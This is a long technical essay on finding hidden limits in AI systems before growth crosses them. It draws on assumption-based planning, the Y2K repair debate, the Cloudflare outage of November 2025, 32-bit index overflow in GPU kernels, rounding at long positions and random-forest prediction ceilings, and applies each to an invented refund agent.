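The test of importance can give surprising answers. Army planners assumed that the Army would fight alongside other countries' forces. Dewar and colleagues did not count this assumption as important, because the Army would operate in much the same way if it fought alone. The plan would not work unless the Army's long-range weapons were effective, but the planners' documents never stated that assumption. The team found 23 assumptions, 8 of them implicit, and in the sample they published, only the implicit ones were arguably important.

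To find implicit assumptions, Dewar and colleagues suggest asking what must be true for each of the organisation's choices to be the right one. The refund agent's owners have chosen to have staff review doubtful cases. This works only if the cases arrive no faster than staff can read them, the agent can tell which cases are doubtful, and a reviewer can spot a wrong decision from the information on the screen. The approvals row of the register covers only whether staff can keep up. If the agent stopped recognising doubtful cases, the queue would get shorter and the row would look better.

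The method can also reveal sudden changes that a growth rate misses. The estimate that the largest refund will reach the training maximum in 4.6 years assumes that the company keeps selling the same kinds of product. If it adds a $1,200 product, the first refund for it will exceed that maximum. Someone in the sales department may know about the new product months before the engineers do.

A long list of assumptions soon becomes unusable, and Dewar and colleagues consider 2,000 clearly too many. They still advise planners to keep doubtful entries until they have checked which are vulnerable, because that check usually shortens the list. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book on the method, Dewar calls the important assumptions "load-bearing". He recommends showing the list to an outsider and presenting it as everything the planners could think of, because the outsider will often name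 something obvious that is missing. He also warns that people forget the assumptions behind a successful plan, because success turns those assumptions into habits.

The remaining steps deal with assumptions that are both important and vulnerable. Planners choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that warn of trouble. They also plan shaping actions to keep each assumption true and hedging actions to prepare for its failure. For the refund agent, hiring reviewers would be a shaping action and writing a procedure for delaying refunds when the queue is full a hedging action.

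Evidence that the method works comes mostly from the people who invented it. Dewar reports that applying it typically reveals one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, which often amazes the planners. In 2000, for example, shortly before the market turned, a manufacturer's head of planning was surprised to learn that the company's plans relied on continued economic growth. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method effective. Still, a refund team could try this one in an afternoon, and modest evidence is enough to justify spending that little time.

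### Was the Y2K search worth its cost?

A team could extend its register and its tests indefinitely, so it has to decide when to stop. The Y2K effort is the largest search for a hidden limit so far, and people still disagree about whether most of the money spent on it did any good.

Even the cost is uncertain. Thomas gives a worldwide range of $300 billion to $500 billion but calls the evidence for it poor. The US government expected to spend $8.4 billion on its own systems between 1996 and 2000, according to Government Executive's *Agencies are 99.9 percent ready for year 2000* (1999). The official figure for Australia was A$12 billion, which the economist John Quiggin thinks may be too high. His *The Y2K scare* (2005) makes the fullest case that most of the spending was wasted.

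The best evidence that the repairs prevented failures comes from tests in which clocks were set forward. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. Chrysler set the clocks at an assembly plant to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. Britain's defence ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. Thomas, who collected these cases, adds that programmers corrected thousands of errors during the 1990s. A system that fails with its clock set forward would very probably have failed on the day, so these tests come close to showing what would have happened without repairs. They don't show how much damage the failures would have done. A reactor shutdown, for example, is expensive but leaves the reactor in a safe state.

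GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), an official review, also credits the repairs. The share of mission-critical federal systems that could handle the new dates rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% in December 1999, and most of the errors that agencies reported after the date change were minor. But GAO was not a neutral judge, because it had spent years pressing agencies to do this work and had written their guides. The review was also meant to draw lessons for managers, not to compare costs with benefits.

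Quiggin points to places that did much less to prepare for Y2K. Italy's official Y2K committee first met in February 1999, and months before the deadline its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. British and American bodies warned travellers about going there, yet Italy had no serious trouble. Many of the 23 million small businesses in the United States were also unprepared, and few reported failures. Quiggin disputes a common explanation, that less prepared countries relied less on computers, arguing that this can't be true of Italy and that countries with older equipment should have had more trouble with two-digit years.

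Quiggin argues that most organisations should have waited for errors and then repaired them, a policy called "fix on failure". Managers had little reason to propose this, because they could expect blame and perhaps a lawsuit if a system failed, whereas if they recommended repairs and nothing went wrong, they could credit the repairs. Quiggin believes this is why the English-speaking countries, where people sue more readily, spent the most.

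Defenders of the repairs, such as Thomas, reply that late starters like Italy benefited from software that suppliers had already corrected for other customers, and from new tools that cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few pennies. A news report from the time, *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, describes how Motorola paid for overtime support that helped keep paging and radio networks in Italy running. Some failures may also have stayed secret. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's Y2K committee, said many people abroad were too embarrassed to report theirs.

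Thomas reproduces estimates that Italy spent $2.5 billion in 1999, or about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. Telephone lines are a crude measure of how much a country depends on computers, but the figures suggest that Italy spent at about half the American rate. Its experience is therefore better evidence on whether the United States needed to spend at twice Italy's rate than on whether it needed to spend anything.

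Quiggin's response to the claim that Italy benefited from other countries' work is that, if this was possible, Australia should have done the same. That is persuasive for any one country, but every country couldn't do this at once, because somebody had to pay for the first repairs and tools.

Quiggin's argument from early failures is also relevant to an AI audit. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and the consultancy Gartner expected 35% of failures to occur before the new year. Since nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, Quiggin concludes that the best estimate for 2000 was zero. This is a fair use of early evidence, but the estimate is less certain than it sounds. If critical failures were independent and Gartner's 35% was correct, then seeing none in 1999 was still consistent, at the usual 95% level, with five or six in 2000. Thomas does list reports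 of serious failures, including 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns and the halt of an oil pumping station that supplied Istanbul.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Quiggin always made an exception for a few mission-critical systems, and Thomas accepts that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat. The evidence supports repairing the most important systems, but gives good reason to doubt that checking everything else was worthwhile. In *Y2K*, a retrospective written 25 years after the event, Quiggin observes that hardly anyone has changed their mind and that nobody did much serious research on costs and benefits.

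### When to wait for a failure

Fix on failure works well when people can notice and repair the failure quickly and can undo the damage. For example, GAO reported that by mid-February 2000, contractors for the Medicare health programme had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, and that officials traced most of them to doctors and other providers who had not upgraded their systems. The contractors returned the claims, so the providers learned of the error and could resubmit them.

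A computer system called PathLAN, which served nine British hospitals, failed much less visibly. It had worked for a decade, but from January 2000 it miscalculated the ages of pregnant women when estimating their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. More than 150 women received wrong results, and the hospitals told some who were at high risk that they needed no further tests. Thomas reports that nobody discovered the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

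Quiggin's exception applies to mission-critical systems that have to be available continuously in real time, such as an aircraft's navigation. The hospitals could probably have managed without PathLAN for a day, so the exception might not have covered it. PathLAN caused harm because it kept running and gave believable but wrong answers. Wrong outputs from AI systems also often look much like right ones, so for these systems it makes more sense to decide what to search by how long an error could go unnoticed.

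The refund agent has both kinds of risk. If the approval queue grows, customers will complain within days, and the company can add staff. If the agent starts paying refunds to people who aren't entitled to them, few of those people will complain. The company will find out late and may never recover the money.

Y2K also had a known date. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* reports the Australian Treasury's observation that this gave firms time to plan alternatives. Companies could also have engineers waiting at midnight. A team that doesn't know where its limit is can't schedule engineers this way, and may first have to find out what kind of failure it has.

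A simple comparison can help to set the budget. A search is worth its cost C if

C < p × (F − R)

where p is the chance that it finds a limit the system would otherwise cross, F is the cost of the failure, including a hurried repair, and R is the cost of repairing the limit in advance. Nobody will know these values exactly, but rough ones are enough to separate a search that is clearly worthwhile from one that clearly isn't. R should include the risk that the repair itself goes wrong. The Pentagon lost its ability to process some satellite intelligence just as 2000 began, and Thomas attributes this to a faulty Y2K fix.

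Tests at the food company Kraft show how small p can be. Kraft tested 832 of the controllers that run its factory machinery and found that about 83 used dates. Of these, 4%, or about three, had a problem. Thomas cites these figures as evidence that the faults were real, but they also mean that Kraft checked about 280 controllers for each fault. This was probably worthwhile, because a failed controller can stop production or spoil the food, but checking 280 office printers to find one fault would be hard to justify.

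Kraft's figures also suggest a way to search with less work. Checking whether a controller used dates was easy and ruled out 90% of them, so only the rest needed a closer look. A team with an AI agent can similarly go through each row of its register, ask which components depend on that quantity, and run its most demanding tests only on those. Three of the refund agent's rows are quick to answer: approvals depend on staffing, run length on the scaffold and the model, and the largest refund on the training data and any spending cap in the code.

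The incentives Quiggin describes may be reversed for AI. Everyone had heard of Y2K, so a manager who ignored it took a personal risk. Hardly anyone will blame a manager for missing an unknown limit, while the cost of searching for it appears in this year's budget. Teams are therefore more likely to search too little than too much. They can improve on the Y2K effort by recording how many hours each search took and what it found, and by tracking the low-risk components they chose not to search. They could then compare searched and unsearched components, a comparison Australia lacked after spending A$12 billion.

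### Does replacing the model remove the limit?

Frequent model replacement is a serious argument for ignoring slow limits in AI systems altogether. A company that changes its model every six months will have done so four times before the refund agent's conversations reach 120 messages. Each new model will have its own learned limits, probably wider ones. Finding the exact length at which the current model begins to fail would mostly be a waste of time, because the company will have retired that model before any customer gets that far.

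*Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, says that the programmers who stored years as two digits relied on the same argument. Alan Greenspan, who wrote such programs in the 1960s and 1970s before running the US Federal Reserve, reportedly told Congress in 1998 that he had never imagined them lasting more than a few years. In an oral history from Columbia Engineering, one speaker remembers raising the problem 22 years early and the boss replying, "Relax, somebody will fix it by then."

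Organisations replaced a great deal of software in those years, but the limit often survived. Thomas explains that two-digit years persisted partly because new programs had to read old files and exchange data with older programs. A commenter on Quiggin's retrospective, who started work as a business programmer in the late 1980s, recalled that people knew about the problem but did nothing about it even when they overhauled programs or wrote new ones. This is one person's memory, but it fits Thomas's explanation. Ariane 5 also reused old alignment software in a new rocket.

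When a company changes the model in an AI system, it usually keeps much of the code, data, prompts and tests, along with any assumptions in the scaffold that suited the old model. The staff who review the refund agent's cases can still approve only 100 an hour after the change. A better model might send them fewer doubtful cases, or it might attract more customers and use up their capacity sooner. If the company trains each new model on the same refund records, the highest refund in the data will still be $1,000. If it changes the model every six months, it could train nine models in a row on data with that maximum before prices reach it.

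The tests also keep the same range when the model changes. If the longest conversation in the test set has 120 messages, a pass doesn't show that a new model can handle 121. The old model's results don't apply to the new one either. Until the team reruns its tests, the highest tested value for the new model is whatever the supplier can vouch for, and the supplier may not have tested anything like a refund conversation.

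The argument from frequent replacement therefore holds only for limits that belong to one model. The register can include another column showing whether each limit survives a change of model. For the refund agent, the limit on staff capacity survives, as does the $1,000 maximum if the training data stays the same. The limits on run length and conversation length may shift with each new model, so the team should rerun the tests for those limits every time and extend the tests before customers reach 8 hours or 120 messages.

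## Fixed limits in the code around a model

The code around a model often stays in use longer than the model. In a large system, this code contains thousands of constants that could be fixed limits, but hardly any of them will ever cause trouble.

### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. One of its services gives every request a bot score, which website owners use to keep out automated programs. A machine-learning model calculates the score from features, which are traits of the request. Because bots change their tactics quickly, every few minutes Cloudflare rebuilds the file that lists these features and sends it to every machine in its network.

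The program that read the file could accept at most 200 features. The company's own account, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), explains that the limit existed because the program reserved memory for the features in advance to run faster. The model used about 60 features, so the limit was about 3.3 times that number.

At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers changed permissions in the database that produced the file. The query that built the file selected the columns of a table by name, without specifying a database. This made no difference while the query had access to only one database. The new permissions gave it access to a second, which held the underlying data, so it also returned the columns of the matching table there. The duplicate rows pushed the file over the cap. Prince writes that the number of rows more than doubled; an exact doubling, from 60 features to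 120, would have stayed under the cap. He does not give the final number of features, only that it was above 200.

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its proxy, the program that handles each request, to a new one, and the two versions failed differently. In the new proxy, the check on the number of features returned an error that no other code handled, so the program crashed and visitors to customers' websites saw an error page. The old proxy kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots would have blocked many human visitors, while those who didn't use it noticed nothing.

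The loud failure was Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019, but an automated test detected it at 11:31, within minutes of the first errors, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. The silent failure, in the old proxy, did less damage, so at about 13:05 engineers moved two other services to that proxy. But if both versions of the proxy had failed silently, there would have been no error pages to alert anyone, and Cloudflare might have had to wait for customers to complain about missing visitors.

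Even the obvious failure was hard to diagnose. The new permissions reached the database machines gradually, so for a while each new file could be good or bad, depending on which machine had built it. The network kept recovering and failing again, which made the engineers suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely outside the company's network, also went down by coincidence. The team wasn't confident of the cause until 13:37, about two hours after the first alarm.

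The permissions change, not slow growth in the number of features, triggered the outage. Tracking that number from month to month would have given no warning, and the margin of 3.3 gave no protection, just as Ariane 4's margin gave none on Ariane 5. But engineers could have found the fault at any time before the outage by loading a file with 201 features.

### Indexes that outgrow 32 bits

Growth does carry AI systems towards another fixed limit, in the programs that run models on graphics processors (GPUs). Programmers call these programs kernels. A GPU stores a table as one long line of cells, row after row. To find a cell, a kernel calculates its index, counting rows and columns from zero:

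index = row × cells per row + column

Kernels often use signed 32-bit integers for indexes because they are faster. The highest possible index is then 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647, which is also the largest timestamp that signed 32-bit Unix time can store.

During training, a language model gives each token a score for every entry in its vocabulary. A text of 16,384 tokens and a vocabulary of 131,072 entries therefore produce a table of 2¹⁴ × 2¹⁷ = 2³¹ cells. Their indexes run from 0 to 2³¹ − 1, which is the largest value a signed 32-bit integer can hold. The next token's row would start at index 2³¹, which wraps round to −2³¹, and the kernel would try to access memory far outside the table. A program that also stores the number of cells in a signed 32-bit integer fails one token sooner, because 2³¹ does not fit.

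At two bytes a score, this table takes up about 4.3 GB. Many older GPUs would have run out of memory before reaching the limit, but current data-centre GPUs have many times as much memory. Beaulieu's *Illegal memory access due to tensor bigger than int32 elements* describes training a model on an 80 GB GPU with TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Batches of 4,096 examples used only 20% of the memory, which suggested room for batches five times as large, but doubling the batch size exceeded the index limit and crashed the program.

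A user of PyTorch, another machine-learning library, reports a similar crash in the step that processes the score table. In the forum post, *The CUDA kernel of torch.nn.CrossEntropyLoss fails*, the user avoids the crash by splitting the table into segments.

Developers were still repairing bugs of this kind in 2026. Flink-ddd's *[Bugfix] Fix int32 overflow in DeepGEMM SiLU/mul FP8 Triton kernel* (2026), merged in May, fixes one in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. When vLLM set aside working memory for a large model, the kernel's index could reach 18,882,756,607, almost nine times the limit.

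A new model can also cross the limit even if its inputs are no longer than before. Many large models contain sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSpeed's *Fix int32 overflow in Triton grouped-GEMM expert offset*, a repair to a library for training large models, describes a kernel that calculated each expert's starting point by multiplying the expert's index by the size of one expert. If each expert has 4,096 × 14,336 numbers, the starting points of the first 37 fit into 32 bits, but the 38th does not. A model with 32 such experts would never trigger the fault, while one with 64 would crash when a token needed one of the later experts. Similarly, if a new model's vocabulary is twice as large, the score table reaches the limit at half as many tokens.

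If a wrong index points to memory that the program is allowed to use, the program doesn't crash, so the operator gets no warning. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Industry Impact · Kernels* describes this failure in kernels for AMD's GPUs. Serving software keeps intermediate results from the text it has processed in a large area of memory called a cache. When a cache grew too large for a 32-bit index to cover, kernels used the wrong row and raised no error. One fix protects caches of about 150 million rows. If several customers share a cache, the wrong row could hold data from another customer's conversation. Short requests almost never reach this limit, so a test suite made up of them would miss the error.

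Using 64-bit integers everywhere would remove the limit, but can make a kernel much slower. When vLLM's developers first tried this in one kernel, it ran about 60 times slower on small GPUs because the larger numbers took up too much of the processor's fastest storage. They replaced the change with haosdent's *[Bugfix] Fix fused MoE int32 overflow in stride\*offset without perf regression* (2026), which widens only one of the numbers in the multiplication. The overflow occurred when operators had turned off chunking, which splits a large input into smaller pieces. Those operators may not have known that chunking also prevented the overflow.

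According to PyTorch's *[inductor] Use 64-bit indexing for large tensors in triton code*, the kernels that the library generates use 32-bit indexes by default to keep their speed, but switch to 64-bit ones if any input or output is too large. Developers have to handle large tensors separately in each hand-written kernel. In April 2026, tmct's *[Ops] Fix int32 overflow in pointer arithmetic across all Triton kernels* proposed repairs to about 83 files in a single library, where 32-bit overflow could cause a crash or silently wrong results. The proposal also adds written rules so that AI code reviewers will flag the same mistake in new code.

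### Rounding errors at long positions

AI developers also save memory and time by storing numbers with fewer digits. The resulting errors can grow with the length of the text, much as the Patriot's clock error grew with running time. A common 16-bit format, BFloat16, keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, while the larger Float32 keeps about seven. BFloat16 can hold every whole number up to 256, but above that only every second one, so 257 becomes 256.

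A language model needs information about the order of its tokens. The usual method, rotary position encoding, takes the list of numbers representing each token and rotates it by angles proportional to the token's position. The model then compares two tokens by multiplying their rotated lists. In exact arithmetic, the effect of position depends only on the distance between the tokens, so moving a pair from positions 10 and 26 to 1,010 and 1,026 makes no difference.

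Wang, Liu and colleagues found in *When Precision Meets Position* (2024) that, in BFloat16, moving all the positions in a text by the same amount changes a model's attention, the weight that each token gives to the tokens before it. It should change nothing. The software they examined calculated the rotation in Float32 but rounded the results to BFloat16 before multiplying them. They tested Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on 50 texts of 4,096 tokens, moving the positions by up to 2,000, and the effect disappeared when they used Float32. Most of the error came from the first token, and it grew as the texts got longer, from 64 tokens to 8,192.

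To test whether this matters in practice, Wang and colleagues trained a model on sequences of 128,000 tokens, each containing several documents. They numbered the positions either continuously or by restarting at each document. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but restarting gave consistently better results on a test of long texts. The researchers think rounding is the reason but say this explanation needs more work. As a remedy, they gave all the documents in a sequence a shared first token at a fixed position. This improved performance on long texts and cut training time by more than half compared with the standard method.

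Suppliers have since released models with context windows of a million tokens, so rounding has not prevented models from accepting long inputs. Rounding also doesn't fit fully into either kind of limit, because an engineer can look up the number format in a configuration file but can't calculate from it the length at which answers become unreliable. A team that switches to a smaller format to save memory should therefore repeat its tests on long inputs.

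### Prompts cut to a default length

Serving software has a setting for the longest prompt it will process, and the default may be far below the model's context window. Some programs reject a longer prompt with an error, while others cut it and give the model what is left. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, long had a default of 2,048 tokens and cut longer prompts without returning an error, even for models that could take 128,000 tokens.

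The model still answers fluently, but without having seen the missing text. In the invented refund agent, the cut might remove the customer's order number or the company's refund rules. Answers can also get worse on long inputs even when the model receives the whole text, but that is a different problem.

Suppose the refund agent's messages average 100 tokens, and the company moves the agent from a supplier's service to its own server, where the default limit is 4,096 tokens. The server can hold about 40 messages, or fewer once the agent's instructions take up some space. The longest conversation now has 30 messages, and this number doubles every year, so the server will start cutting conversations in about five months. The register will still show a tested value of 120 messages and two years left, because the team ran those tests on the supplier's service.

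Two quick checks can reveal that a prompt was cut short. Serving software usually reports how many tokens it processed, and the team can compare this with the number it sent. A tester can also put a code word at the start of a long prompt and ask the model to repeat it.

### How to search for fixed limits

To find these limits, engineers first list the maximum counts, buffer sizes, timeouts and small integer types in the code and configuration. They should include defaults that nobody on the team chose, and ask suppliers about code they can't see. Such a list would have included Cloudflare's cap of 200, but not the query that caused the system to exceed it.

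The next step, tracing what feeds each value, would have led to that query. The number of features came from a file, which came from a query whose result depended on permissions. At each link, the engineer asks what could change the value without anyone touching the code that contains the limit. Products need special care because each factor can look harmless. For example, 16,384 and 131,072 are both far below 2³¹, but their product is exactly 2³¹.

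Runtime Verification, a company that checks software for errors, found an overflow defect when it rewrote a C program in Rust. The program calculated the size of an image buffer by multiplying width, height and bits per pixel in 32-bit arithmetic, and the result could be too large to fit. The company ran both versions on the same inputs and traced a mismatch in their outputs to the defect. This method can reveal silent failures because it doesn't require a crash or a known correct answer, but it won't help if both versions have the same limit.

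Tracing also shortens the list, as it did when Kraft ruled out the controllers that did not use dates. A constant can be checked later if none of the drifting quantities in the register feed into it and no other team's change could affect it.

Engineers then test each remaining limit just below, at and just above its value. This would have meant files with 199, 200 and 201 features for Cloudflare, and it means texts of 16,383, 16,384 and 16,385 tokens for the score table. The middle test matters because of errors like the one in Cisco's drives, which failed when an index reached one more than the limit.

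Tests of very large tables can still require little memory and computation. *cuda index width*, a set of instructions for AI coding agents that work on PyTorch, recommends the smallest number format that still causes the overflow. At one byte a cell, a table of 2³¹ cells takes only about 2.1 GB. The instructions also recommend checking sample values on both sides of the boundary instead of the whole table, and using a tool that detects when a kernel reads or writes outside its own memory.

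Finally, the team checks what the program does when a value exceeds the limit. It may crash, refuse the input, cut it short, substitute a default value or continue with a wrong number. Cloudflare's engineers ended their outage by manually restoring an earlier version of the file. A program could do this automatically by rejecting an oversized file, keeping the last good one and raising an alarm. Prince said Cloudflare's plans included checking its internal configuration files as strictly as files from users and adding more switches for turning off a feature across the whole network.

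The best response to an error depends on what the component does. If a conversation is too long for the refund agent, passing it to staff is probably safest. But staff can handle only 100 cases an hour, so the team should estimate how many such conversations to expect before relying on staff to take them.

### Review, static analysis and formal proof

A person or AI model reviewing the code can consider what it is for, and so might notice that a query should name its database. Leaving the name out was a logic bug, because it broke an implicit rule about how the software should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. It also reports that, of four methods for finding them with language models, the simplest ones worked best. A first review therefore takes little effort, but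 if it finds nothing, the code may still contain bugs that it missed.

Static analysis checks code against fixed rules without running it. Rust's standard checker has an optional rule that flags the instruction behind the crash in Cloudflare's new proxy, which is written in Rust. Another rule could flag every 32-bit multiplication that produces an index. A tool can apply such rules to every file, but it may flag many lines whose values will never come near the limit, and vLLM's slow first repair shows why a team can't simply change them all. A rule about error handling also would not have revealed that a permissions change could push a file past 200 features.

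A formal proof can show that code has a property for every input in a stated range, not only for the tested values. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs cover 239 small test programs that use these libraries, and show that each program will finish normally, without a crash or memory error, for any input under 64 MB.

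This guarantee does not cover a 65 MB file. It also applies only to single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and one type of processor. GPU kernels, which run thousands of threads at once, are well outside these conditions. But Anthropic and Theorem had to state the conditions to prove anything, so an operator can compare them with the system's actual inputs. The Ariane board wanted developers to declare restrictions in this way.

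A proof that a program never crashes would not rule out a silent failure. During the outage, Cloudflare's old proxy did not crash, but it gave every visitor a score of zero. A proof for the new proxy would not have helped either if it had assumed a file of at most 200 features. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus explain that a proof applies only to its specification, which is the exact statement of what the code should do, and to its model of the system. They discuss an experiment in which Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude translate the code of a toolkit for building agents into formal mathematics, which led to 16 sets of repairs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but point out that finding them doesn't establish that the rest of the code is correct.

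People still have to check the specification. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) of Google used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a program checked. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that readers have to trust. Those lines are far less to review than the proof, but an error in them could undermine the result.

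Such errors seem to occur. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) is one side of a public dispute with Cryspen, a company that sells verified cryptography. It reports two errors in the mathematical specification of one Cryspen library. It also reports that a 32-bit message counter in another library could overflow, after which the software would reuse a number that must be different for every message. The counter would take 136 years to overflow at one message a second, but 72 minutes at a million a second.

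The tools for checking proofs can also have hidden limits. Ilunga (2026), in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a bug in Lean, a widely used language for writing and checking proofs. A function that extracts part of a text went wrong at astronomically large positions, and Ilunga used this to make a bogus proof of the theorem look valid. The bug was outside the kernel, the small core that checks proofs, and Lean's developers have fixed it. *log who watches the watchers*, from kirancodes.me, reports a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, found during random tests of a file-compression library that AI agents had written and proved correct.

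These errors are a reason to keep testing code after proving it correct, and to save proofs for small components where a mistake would be expensive. In the refund agent, the code that enforces the spending cap is a good candidate because it is short and the property is easy to state: the agent never pays out more than the cap. Proving the whole scaffold correct would take much more work, and the team would first have to write down exactly what it should do in every situation. For most of the other limits on the list, a review and three boundary tests are a better use of the team's time.

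## Limits a model learns from its training data

Regression trees and random forests, which companies use to predict things like prices and demand, can never predict a value higher than the highest one in their training data. This limit can be proved in a few lines, but for most models, nobody can work out from the code where a learned limit lies.

### The ceiling on a random forest

A regression tree uses a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether an order cost more than $300, to sort each input to one of its end points. It then predicts the average value of the training examples that reached the same end point. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each grown from a different sample of the data.

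Every prediction is therefore a weighted average of the training values y₁ to yₙ:

prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

A random forest's prediction is a weighted average of the target values in its training data. The weights depend on the input, but they are never negative and always add up to 1, so the prediction can't exceed the largest of those values, whatever the input. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) gives this argument and also reports that plain linear regression beat a random forest at predicting corn yields in Iowa.

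Suppose the invented refund agent used a random forest to calculate refunds, and the company had trained the forest on refunds of up to $1,000. If prices kept rising 5% a year, the correct refund would be $1,000 × 1.05² = $1,102.50 two years after it reached that maximum. The forest would then underpay by at least $102.50, and three years later by at least $276. The shortfall would probably be larger, because the forest averages its biggest training refund with smaller ones. The program would raise no error, although an underpaid customer might well complain.

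Astronomers have seen the same flat predictions from a random forest that estimates the size of planets around other stars. *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019) describes changing one input at a time for the planet TOI-163 b while holding the others constant. The forest predicted the same radius for every stellar temperature below 4,500 kelvin, including temperatures outside the training range. In simulations for *Progression* (2024), an ordinary random forest performed worst of four methods in every test beyond the training range.

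Gradient-boosted trees add up corrections instead of taking an average, so this exact ceiling does not apply to them, but their predictions still stop changing with an input once it passes the last threshold in the yes-or-no tests. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) explores one solution, in which the trees set the parameters of a separate forecasting formula whose predictions can go beyond the training values. For refunds, a simpler fix would be to have the forest predict the share of the purchase price to pay back, which stays between 0 and 1 however high prices rise.

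### What neural networks do instead

Neural networks, including language models, have no such ceiling. Xu and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that, for very wide two-layer networks built from a common component called a ReLU, the output approaches a straight line as the input moves away from the training data in any direction.

Continuing in a straight line works well if the true relationship is also a straight line. If it is a curve, the error can grow without limit. For example, suppose the right answer is the square of the input, and training covers inputs from 0 to 10. If the network continued with the slope of the curve at 10, it would predict 300 for an input of 20, but the right answer is 400. A forest trained on the same data could not predict more than 100. The network is closer, but nothing in its output shows that it is less reliable there than inside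 the training range.

A large language model is much more complicated than these networks, and its training range has many dimensions. The ordinary text it was trained on certainly included sums above $1,000, even if the company then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on refund records that stop at that amount. Nobody can calculate which of the two ranges will govern its decision on a $1,200 refund, so the company has to test the model on refunds of that size.

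### Positions the model has never processed

Text length is the most thoroughly studied learned limit in language models. The usual position encoding, described earlier, turns the distance between two tokens into an angle. A model trained on texts of up to 8,000 tokens never processes two tokens 20,000 positions apart during training, so training hasn't adjusted its response to the angle for that distance.

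Developers can rescale the positions so that a longer text fits into the familiar range of angles. The model can then accept the text, but may not use it well. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports tests of two versions of the Italian language model EngGPT2, both extended this way, on 13 kinds of task at lengths from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The version without further training got sharply worse as the texts grew longer, while the version also trained on long texts was substantially more accurate at every length.

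Training on longer texts can also hurt performance. According to *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), performance tends to level off or fall once the training length is roughly 10 to 100 times the average length of the test texts. A supplier that trains its next model on much longer documents could therefore make it slightly worse at short messages, so a team should repeat its tests on short texts as well as long ones.

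### Falling performance inside the context window

Accuracy often falls well before an input fills the context window, and one reason lies in how attention works. When a model needs a fact from earlier in the text, each earlier token gets a score s, and its share of the model's attention is

share = e^s / (sum of e^s over all the tokens)

Suppose the token that holds the fact scores 10, and 1,000 irrelevant tokens score 0. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,026, the fact gets 22,026 / 23,026, or 96% of the attention. Adding 9,000 more irrelevant tokens lowers its share to 69%. If the original text instead gains one competing token that also scores 10, the share falls to 49%, and with five it falls to 17%. A real model has many attention mechanisms working at once, but this example shows why a few similar statements can draw more attention away from the fact than thousands of irrelevant words.

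Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested whether five small open models could recall a statement from earlier in a text. Each text contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete the same sentence at the end. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B was at least 96% accurate up to 32,000 tokens. When Liu filled the same space with similar statements about secret codes, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Most of the drop came from statements that gave a different code for the same word, while statements about other words made little difference.

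This suggests that a short conversation in which the customer mentions two amounts for the same order may be harder for the refund agent than a long one full of small talk. The evidence comes from one artificial task and models with at most 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the finding may not hold in the same form for the largest models.

Liu also disputes an earlier finding that length alone harms performance. The earlier experiment hid the filler from the model's attention but left the position numbers unchanged, and performance still fell. Liu repeated this with the secret codes. Hiding 32,000 tokens of filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. The likely reason is that hiding the text leaves a long jump in the position numbers, which never occurs in training. The earlier experiment may therefore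 have crossed a different learned limit from the one it was meant to measure.

Longer inputs may still hurt performance on other tasks. On a test of general knowledge and reasoning, adding 4,096 tokens of neutral text lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score only from 59.1% to 57.5%, but adding the same amount of blank space lowered it to 36.0%. Such long stretches of blank space are probably rare in training texts.

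### Tests on larger models

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested three abilities in 30 models, including some of the strongest available, on inputs from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Recall, or finding a fact in the input, held up well. State tracking, such as following balls under cups through a long series of swaps, declined smoothly as inputs grew longer. Pattern learning, such as predicting a chess player's next move from past games, sometimes improved at first, because longer inputs contained more examples, and then declined. On the last two abilities, some models lost as much as 80% of their score between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens.

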